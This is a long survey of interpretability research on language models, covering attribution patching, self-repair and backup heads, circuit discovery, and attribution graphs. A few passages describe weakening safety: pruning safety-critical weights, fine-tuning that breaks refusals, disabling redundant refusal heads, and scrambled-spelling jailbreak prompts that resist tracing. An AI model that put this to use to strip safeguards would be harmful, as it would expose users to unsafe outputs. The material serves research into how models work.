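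Some earlier corrections used only the curvature of the component's own nonlinear function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network downstream was 2 to 66 times larger and had almost no correlation with this local curvature. Correcting with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction. Their method computes the network-level term with one additional backward pass, because it needs only the product $H\delta$, not the full matrix $H$.

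They tested it partly on indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task that Sutter and colleagues used. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
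|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2, comparing numbers | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction works very well on IOI in two of the models but barely helps with factual recall. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error because the patch was too large for the expansion. The same thing happens with $M(a) = 1 - e^{-a}$ when a patch moves $a$ from 0 to 4. The true effect is 0.98. The first-order estimate is 4, and the correction subtracts 8, giving −4, which has the wrong sign. Four corrected steps of length 1 give 0.78.

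Integrated gradients that follow one component at a time are about as accurate as the stepwise correction in most of the smaller models, given the same amount of computation. For models of 8 billion weights, Zhang and Wang estimate that these integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Their one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours, so the practical gain is mostly in computing time.

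A correction that is large relative to the original estimate is also a sign that the estimate may be wrong. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names had the 7th largest true effect on IOI, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. Its correction was 1.32 times as large as its estimate, far above the suggested cutoff of 0.3, and applying the correction moved it up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, the same cutoff caught 89% of estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were wrong by that much. The cutoff is therefore acceptable for choosing which components to recheck, but not for rejecting scores outright.

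### Redundancy and backup heads

An accurate measurement of a component's effect can still understate its role. Suppose a later neuron outputs $\min(1, a + b)$, where $a$ and $b$ come from two heads and both equal 1. Removing either head alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Both heads therefore score zero under single ablation. They also score zero under attribution patching, because a small change in either one doesn't affect the output. Patching in the other direction does detect them, because restoring either one in a run where both are 0 brings the output back to 1.

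Some backups are harder to find because they become active only after another component fails. In 2023, Wang and colleagues identified three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small that write the correct name, such as "Mary", to the output in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They also found eight backup name movers that compensate when those three are removed. The same year, McGrath and colleagues reported that later attention layers contributed more after an earlier one was ablated, which they called the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda concluded in 2024 that such self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

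In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the GPT-2 backups matter. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin between the right and wrong names from 2.57 to only 2.29, because the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore measure each remaining head's effect twice, before and after removing the name movers, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a random backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution method on the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they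 instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method was detecting backups for the name movers specifically.

The method needs a known set of primary heads to start from, and it was much less reliable in other settings. Across twelve tests on other sets of heads and prompts, its scores had an average rank agreement of only 0.12 with the repair that Gong and colleagues measured directly. In each of eight other models, the heads it selected completed a circuit better than random heads, but they outperformed the model's next most obvious candidates in only five.

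### How much do models compensate?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared self-repair on IOI across six Pythia models, which had all trained on the same data in the same order. They removed heads that retrieve the right name and split the result into parts:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads, and $H$ is how far the margin between the names actually falls. $B$ is the net change in the contributions of other components, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalization. $R$ comes from copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name that the model already favours, so they subtract less when the model favours "Mary" less.

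The last column of the table shows the results of holding both the copy-suppression heads and selected backup heads at their normal outputs. All values are in logits, and a negative fall means the margin rose.

| Model size | Contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with repair blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
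| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models recovered the whole loss, while the largest recovered only about a third. One reason is that copy suppression normally subtracts 1.1 logits in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model, so there is less suppression to release. The larger models still have backups. At 12B, holding the selected backups at their normal outputs increased the damage by 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the remaining heads was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changes in different heads may partly cancel, but they haven't tested this.

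The study covers one task with templated sentences, so the trend may not apply to other abilities. If it does, ablating single components understates their importance most in small models, whose components researchers study most often. A head that seems more important in a large model than in a small one may only have less effective backups in the large model.

Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation of self-repair, in which other components don't switch on at all. In four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. They then varied the dose $\lambda$ on these core neurons and measured the contribution $E_r$ of other components downstream. Most followed a straight line:

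$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component contributes more to the verdict as the core neurons contribute less. One such neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 when the model ran normally and +3.9 under a strong dose against the core. The components' contributions changed roughly linearly with dose. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each component's range. If a component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were negative.

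The researchers chose the 81 components because their output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. The straight line also fails at stronger doses. But the account fits copy suppression well, since those heads already subtract from the answer before any ablation. It may also fit the GPT-2 backups, because they already contributed 0.57 with the name movers in place. Weights also partly predict which components will respond. In the four models, the alignment between a core neuron's output weights and a component's input weights correlated with the size of the component's slope at 0.55 to 0.82, but didn't predict the slope's sign.

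Layers also oppose each other in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers wrote partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine of about −0.2, and layers further apart generally didn't. Intervening on one layer's contribution changed how strongly the next layer corrected it. Suppose a layer adds 10 in some direction and the next layer responds by adding −2. Removing the 10 also removes the −2, so the stream loses only 8. This pattern can't explain the backup heads found in GPT-2, which was one of the two families without it.

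The amount of self-repair can also change after training. A head's self-repair is roughly its direct contribution minus the drop in output when it is removed. If a head contributes 3 logits and removing it lowers the output by only 1, the rest of the model has made up for the other 2. In an early investigation, *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on IOI increased self-repair for one name mover. An ablation result from before fine-tuning may therefore not hold afterwards.

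### Do circuits recur, and are they specific?

Li and Subramani tested whether circuits were specific and whether the components that matter on one example of a task also matter on others. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenging parts of the ARC science exam. The five models were Qwen3 4B and two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

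For each task, they scored every component on 1,000 prompts and listed the top 10% for each prompt. A component entered the task's circuit if it appeared in at least half of these lists. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's list that belongs to the task's circuit. They then ablated the circuit and measured the damage on 200 new prompts.

They did all this with both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which computes gradients through a modified backward pass that treats attention patterns and normalization as fixed. In the table, necessity is measured relative to matched random sets and the specificity gap relative to the other tasks' circuits, in percentage points of accuracy.

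| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific. Circuits of neurons were specific, but they included very little of what the model used on any one prompt.

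Much of this recurrence and overlap comes from which components the circuits contain. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and the top 10% of its components is only 24 components. More than 90% of the components in its EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks, so each circuit included nearly all the MLP blocks in the model. Such circuits are bound to recur across examples and overlap across tasks. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, regardless of the task.

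Li and Subramani separated the components that two tasks shared from those exclusive to one. For five of the six tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed unrelated tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Addition was a partial exception, since removing its exclusive components eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

The two attribution methods also differed in which components they identified as important. Their circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. Two circuits of 20 components with that overlap would share seven or eight. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

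In Gemma 2 2B, features behaved much like single neurons, although they might seem a good compromise between neurons and large blocks. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and both were about equally specific. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, which makes them easier to inspect.

The IOI results suggest why reuse can be low. Removing the features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own top features made the right name far less likely. The recurring features probably represent the sentence template, and the features that identify the name vary from prompt to prompt. A circuit built only from recurring features can therefore omit the ones that produce the answer.

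None of the tasks requires a long answer or several steps, and larger models might have circuits that are both consistent and specific. Until someone finds such circuits, a researcher who edits a whole MLP block to change one fact should expect effects on other tasks. Li and Subramani say their results apply less directly to safety methods that change directions in activation space instead of whole components.

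### Language units and safety-critical weights

Calling a component a "language unit" or "safety head" implies that it is specific to that function as well as necessary for it. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for language units in 18 models with the method neuroscientists use to find the brain's language network. Removing these units severely impaired the models on language tasks, but removing random units didn't.

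The random control shows that these particular units matter for language. To call them specialized, researchers would also want to see that removing them spares other abilities. This is hard to test because language models receive nearly every reasoning problem in words, so a model that can no longer parse the question will fail at logic too. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for similar networks for reasoning and social understanding and found them in only some models.

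Safety labels need the same checks. Ahmad and colleagues found single neurons that account for half of a model's true-or-false verdict on simple statements. Such a neuron would be an obvious place to monitor a model for dishonesty, but their experiments don't establish that it would respond the same way when a model misleads a user in conversation.

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for weights in Llama 2 chat models that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for general ability, and isolated about 3% of the weights. Removing these weights undermined the models' safety with little loss of general ability. This is much stronger evidence that the weights matter specifically for safety than a rise in harmful answers alone, which could also result from general damage. However, average scores on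 general tests can hide the loss of a narrower skill that refusals depend on, such as recognizing sarcasm.

Even with a specific result of this kind, protecting the identified weights may not be enough to keep a model safe. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning could still break the models' safety when they restricted how much the safety-critical weights could change. Redundancy can also lead an auditor who removes heads one at a time to miss heads that matter. If two heads are each enough to trigger a refusal, removing either one alone won't prevent it, but an attacker who disabled both would succeed.

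## Tracing connections: circuits and attribution graphs

Ablating a head shows how much the model depends on it, but not which later components use its output. Removing either of two heads can reduce performance by the same amount, even if one detects a repeated name and the other writes the answer. Researchers intervene on the edges between heads to find out how they work together.

### Path patching

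Path patching replaces an attention head's output only in the input to one chosen component, whereas ordinary activation patching lets every later component receive the replacement. Wang and colleagues used path patching in 2023 to find the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for IOI, the name-completion task. Their result became a standard example of a circuit in a language model.

Their normal prompts were sentences in which one of two names repeats, like the earlier one about Mary and John. The corrupted prompts had three different names, such as Alice, Bob and Carol, so that no name repeated. Suppose the question is whether head A affects where a later head B attends. The test takes three steps:

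1. Run the model on both prompts and save every head's output.
2. Run the normal prompt again with A's output from the corrupted prompt, but hold every other head before B at its normal output. Record the query that B computes.
3. Run the normal prompt once more, replace only B's query with the recorded one, and let everything after B recompute.

If "Mary" leads "John" by 3 logits in the normal run and by 1 in the last run, the connection from A to B's query accounts for 2 of the 3 logits. Keeping the other heads fixed in step 2 prevents A from reaching B through them. The original version recomputes the MLP blocks, so a "direct" connection between two heads may pass through an MLP block.

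Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They found that the name movers had the largest direct effect on the answer, then used path patching into the name movers' queries to find earlier heads that make them attend less to "John". Those heads in turn depended on others that detect that "John" has already occurred. The full circuit had 26 of the model's 144 heads. It amounts to a simple algorithm: find the repeated name, turn attention away from it and copy the remaining name.

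The heads that detect repetition show why edges matter for assigning roles. They help only because of what later heads do with their output. That output doesn't need to favour "Mary", so projecting it onto the vocabulary could easily miss their part in the task. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) retraced parts of the circuit through the specific features that heads use to pass information to each other, and found details of redundant paths that earlier studies had missed.

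### The ACDC pruning loop

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow. Conmy and colleagues automated much of the work in 2023 with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which starts with the whole graph and removes edges. Researchers supply pairs of normal and corrupted prompts and a threshold $\tau$. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Start at the output and take one of the edges that lead into it.
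2. Replace what that edge carries with its value from the corrupted prompt, and run the model.
3. Measure the KL divergence from the full model's output. If it has risen by less than $\tau$, leave the edge corrupted for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat this for the component's other incoming edges, then move back to the next component.
5. At the end, discard any component that no longer has a path to the output.

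A higher threshold for keeping an edge gives a smaller circuit. Testing each edge requires a new run of the model, so researchers often estimate the effects of edges from gradients instead.

ACDC never revisits a decision, so the order in which it tests edges can determine the result. The earlier neuron that outputs $\min(1, a + b)$ is an example, with both inputs at 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If the algorithm tests $a$ first, it removes that edge and then has to keep $b$. If it tests $b$ first, it removes $b$ and keeps $a$. Both circuits reproduce the output, but neither shows that the model has a backup.

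### Attribution graphs

The nodes in these circuits are usually whole heads and MLP blocks, which take part in many unrelated tasks. An attribution graph uses features as its nodes instead and covers a single prompt. The version described here comes from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025).

An MLP block is an obstacle to drawing edges between features because its neurons respond nonlinearly to everything that enters it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replace the MLP blocks with a transcoder. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

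$$\hat m_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell} \, a^k$$

Here $\hat m_\ell$ is the estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$, $a^k$ is the activity of the features that read at layer $k$, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}$ contains the weights those features use to write to layer $\ell$. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

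With the transcoder in place of its MLP blocks, the 18-layer model produced the same most likely token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts the original model got wrong or was very confident about. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add the transcoder's errors back in as constants and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt. This match is no evidence that the features are right, because the constants would make up the difference for any set of features.

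With attention and normalisation frozen, the total input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight linking it to the target, added up over every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and only two features are active. A "France" feature has an activation of 3 on the token "France", and a "say Paris" feature responds at "is". At "is", one attention head puts 0.8 of its attention on the token "France". The head's output-value matrix transforms the "France" feature's output vector, and the dot product of the result with the "say Paris" feature's input vector is 2.5. The weight between the two features is then $0.8 \times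 2.5 = 2$, and the edge is the activation times the weight, $3 \times 2 = 6$. The table gives the whole graph, with made-up values for the other weights.

| Source | Target | Activation × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" feature | "say Paris" feature | 3 × 2 | 6 |
| Transcoder error | "say Paris" feature | constant | 2 |
| "France" feature | "Paris" logit | 3 × 1 | 3 |
| "say Paris" feature | "Paris" logit | 8 × 0.75 | 6 |
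| Transcoder error | "Paris" logit | constant | 1 |

The "say Paris" feature receives $6 + 2 = 8$. A transcoder feature's activation equals its input if the input exceeds a threshold, so this feature's activation is also 8. The logit receives $3 + 6 + 1 = 10$.

To find how much each node matters overall, the researchers divide every edge by the total input to its target, using absolute values, and add up all the paths to the output. The "France" feature supplies 0.3 of the logit's input directly. It also supplies 0.75 of the input to "say Paris", which supplies 0.6 of the logit's, so its total influence is $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.75$. For a large graph, with the normalised edges in a matrix $A$, the same calculation is

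$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

A drawback of using absolute values is that they hide cancellation. If a target's only two incoming edges were 5 and −5, each would count as half of the target's input, although together they contribute nothing.

### Error nodes and pruning

The other quarter of the influence in the example comes from error nodes, which represent what the transcoder failed to reproduce. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a researcher tracing the graph backwards has to stop there. If the token "France" supplies the entire input to the "France" feature, 75% of the influence on the logit can be traced back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this share the replacement score. Their completeness score is more lenient because it gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are mostly features.

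Error nodes are most troublesome on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, the model refused. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had set off the refusal. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use text like this, so the method is limited where it would be most valuable.

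Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. On one prompt that asks for an acronym, this left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. Pruning less left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. The researchers then group similar features by hand, so the final diagram depends partly on their judgement.

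### Testing the edges

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same output differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues check for this by changing a feature's activation in the original model. In the "Paris" example, halving the activation of the "France" feature should reduce the input to "say Paris" from 8 to 5. If 5 is still above the threshold, the logit should fall by 1.5 directly and by 2.25 through "say Paris".

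In one test, researchers made an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku computing 36 + 59. The graph had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the first path, left the second mostly intact, and changed the model's answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 would fit the model adding 9 + 9 instead of 6 + 9. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the digits.

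They also compared the graphs with interventions on a larger scale. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The two models diverged further with each later layer. An edge between nearby features is therefore fairly good evidence of influence, but a long chain of edges is much weaker evidence.

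The tests of individual graphs were also easier to pass than they appear from these figures. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, looked only at the direction of the effects, and chose the range of layers that gave the strongest result. They kept attention frozen too, so their changes couldn't redirect a head's attention.

Even when an edge is correct, the features it connects may be mislabeled. From ordinary text examples, the researchers took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5". When they plotted its activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they found that it detects a 6 and a 9 in the inputs, which is an earlier step in the addition. They can't make such a plot for a feature that seems to represent harmful requests.

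Features can also be too narrow. None of Haiku's features was active on all twelve prompts that the model completed with "during", although each prompt should have activated a general "say during" feature.

Inactive features are a further gap. Haiku has features for declining to answer, which other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. To explain why it invents facts about an unfamiliar person, one has to know why the declining features were silent, but by default the graph includes only active ones. Attempts to find connections that hold across prompts have the same weakness. To filter out interference weights, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the virtual weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a measure of how much they are active together:

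$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]} \, V_{ij}$$

This removes many connections that make no sense. But if feature $i$ always silences feature $j$, the two are never active together, so the formula gives 0 and removes a perfectly effective inhibitory connection along with the interference.

### Why attention goes where it does

Ameisen and colleagues consider frozen attention one of the method's most significant limitations, and found many prompts for which it made the graphs "essentially useless". One was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than some other word, which is what needs explaining. Similarly, the largest calculation in the "Paris" example depends on an attention share of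 0.8 that the graph doesn't explain.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this four months later. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, a head's raw attention score is a sum over pairs of them:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i \, b_j \, \left(u_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K \, v_j\right) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

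Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the position that attends, and $b_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at the position it may attend to. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, which the researchers sort by size. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge to learn which heads' scores to examine.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the researchers found that some heads copy information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", marking it as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers stopped these heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", the model no longer repeated "Sally" and instead produced common names for aunts. They had to change 3–10% of the model's heads for this to work, apparently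 because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

The method also clarified how Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Features that mark an answer as correct were active on the option "1945" and made the heads that supply the letter B attend to it. Ameisen and colleagues had suspected this but couldn't test it with their original graphs.

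The new graphs have drawbacks. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which break the residual stream at each layer into features. Edges that pass through MLP blocks are no longer linear as a result, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied. The method also explains only raw attention scores. A head can attend to a position because the other positions score low, and the researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

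Other work has continued on the same problem. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts, including ones for categories of meaning. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for inspecting what individual heads do across many texts. But these additions haven't become standard. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, still lists frozen attention among its limitations.

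### Tests by other researchers

Since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), outside researchers have been able to draw attribution graphs for open models. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) tested whether these graphs change in the right places when a model's knowledge changes. They edited the weights of Gemma-2-2B so that, for example, it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. Using the same transcoder, they compared graphs for the same prompt before and after the edit, looking for features that had appeared or disappeared.

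Across 500 edits, about 94% of the edited model's graph initially counted as newly active. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much features changed on prompts about facts they hadn't edited, and kept only the features that changed by more than nearly all of those amounts. After this filtering, 14% of the graph was associated with the new fact and 3% with the old one.

To test whether the features mattered, the researchers changed groups of them in the unedited model. The table shows the average-adjusted change in the logit of the new or old answer for the top 5% of features on each side, over 24 edits. These features are compared with an equal number that had the most influence in the ordinary attribution graph.

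| Goal | Features chosen by the edit | Features with most influence |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer, all features | 9.98 | 5.90 |
| Raise the new answer, filtered features | 8.16 | 4.94 |
| Lower the old answer, all features | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer, filtered features | −24.8 | −35.3 |

The edit was better at finding features that could introduce the new answer, but plain influence did as well or better for suppressing the old one. This result is mixed for Circuit-Diff but fairly good for attribution graphs, since the influence scores come from the graph itself. However, a model needs far less than a 40-logit drop to change its answer, so the patches may have disrupted much else. The edit also worsened the transcoder's fit, lowering the replacement score on edited prompts by a median of about 0.3. Some of the features that appeared or disappeared may reflect this misfit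 rather than the new fact.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, asked whether a graph's overall shape predicts errors. They studied models that answer questions from retrieved documents, and drew graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers on each of three benchmarks. The graphs for correct answers tended to have longer paths, more connections and less concentration on a single hub. A classifier trained on the graphs was 11.53% more accurate, on average, than the model was when asked whether its own answer was right.

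Guo and colleagues' result doesn't show anything about individual components, because they added together all the features at each token position. Each node in their graphs is therefore a token at a certain layer, not a feature or a head. They also call an answer "unfaithful" if another language model judged it incorrect, but a model can get the right answer while ignoring the documents. The comparison also favours the graphs, because the classifier had training examples and the model judging itself had none. Longer answers may produce graphs of a different shape, and testing a classifier that used only the lengths of the question, documents and answer would help show whether length explains the result.

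Guo and colleagues then strengthened attention to the question and weakened early attention to the documents, which raised accuracy from 56.5% to 61.6% on questions with misleading passages. This supports their view that the models lose track of the question, though they compared the intervention only with leaving attention unchanged.

### How much circuits vary

Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging scores over many prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) argue that such a circuit is a statistical estimate and needs a measure of uncertainty. They calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts and found that the effects varied widely, even among prompts of the same kind. Gradient approximations added further noise. The resulting circuits changed when they resampled the data, paraphrased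 the prompts or altered the settings of the analysis.

For example, suppose one edge has an effect of 2 on half of all prompts and 0 on the rest, while another always has an effect of 0.9. The first has the higher average over all prompts, 1, but in a random sample of ten, the second has the higher average 38% of the time. If the circuit has room for only one of them, repeating the study could easily give a different circuit. With 1,000 prompts, the second edge would rank higher only about 0.1% of the time. Even then, the average would misdescribe the first edge, whose effect is always either 0 or 2.

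Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the whole analysis on resampled data and reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap. They measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 60 have an index of 60/140, or 0.43.

### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

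Low overlap could mean that the model does the task in several ways, or that the search found several descriptions of the same way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The models in their study had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, completing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They ran ACDC three times on each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, in five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

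Edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialized and those for rare tokens were larger. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activity from a prompt with rare tokens could replace activity from one with common tokens. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC was selecting one of several interchangeable sets of edges, much as it would in the $\min(1, a + b)$ example.

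This could also have happened if their tests were too crude to detect a real difference, so they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorized answer after another. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for copying and recall, and the same tests detected the difference in all six. This makes the token frequency result much more convincing, although it doesn't rule out differences between features inside a component.

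The study also found a flaw in how researchers often test circuits. Many keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes at least one, so a circuit with a single edge from a head that has 50 would be tested with all 50. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, compared with keeping only the edges ACDC had selected. A high score on the looser test may show that the circuit includes the right heads, but it is poor evidence about the connections between them.

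Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, reach a different conclusion from tasks whose structure varies. They calculate the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the lead of the right answer over the wrong one in logits, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component's activity taken from a different prompt.

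A circuit can score highly even if it combines more than one mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. The circuit for boxes scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit extracted from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its edges, 15% belonged only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the box circuit, 28% to both and 2% to neither. A researcher could not have told from its scores alone that it combined two mechanisms.

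Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, such as IOI sentences with two or three people. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first box in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth box.

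The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since both find that overlap between circuits is a poor guide to whether they share a mechanism. In the second study, the median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all. If anything distinguishes mechanisms, it is whether each circuit works on the other's inputs. A model probably doesn't need different methods to copy rare and common words, but finding the eighth item in a list may well require something that isn't needed to find the first.

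The 86 one-way pairs are the hardest to interpret. A model might use one mechanism for simple sentences and the same mechanism with extra steps for complicated ones. The circuit from the complicated sentences would then work on both kinds, while the circuit from the simple ones would fail on the complicated ones. Some failures may also come from the search for circuits, since Rai and colleagues allowed for chance variation in the test prompts but not for variation from extracting the circuit again. A stricter standard would count two mechanisms as different only if their circuits transfer worse than repeated extractions from the same prompts do. The drop from 0.93 to 0.27 would probably still meet it, but smaller drops might not.

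Even a single prompt can have alternative circuits. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave small models questions that take two steps. One had the answer "Scar" and the intermediate step "Simba", the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with that from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while replacing the activity of random neurons never did.

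Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change one model's preference, and the other models needed seven and eight. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the model's preference. This was more common when the model was less sure of its answer, although Yavuz noticed the pattern only after looking at some of the results. The experiment doesn't trace the connections between the neurons, so it doesn't show whether two such subsets feed the same later component or work through separate routes.

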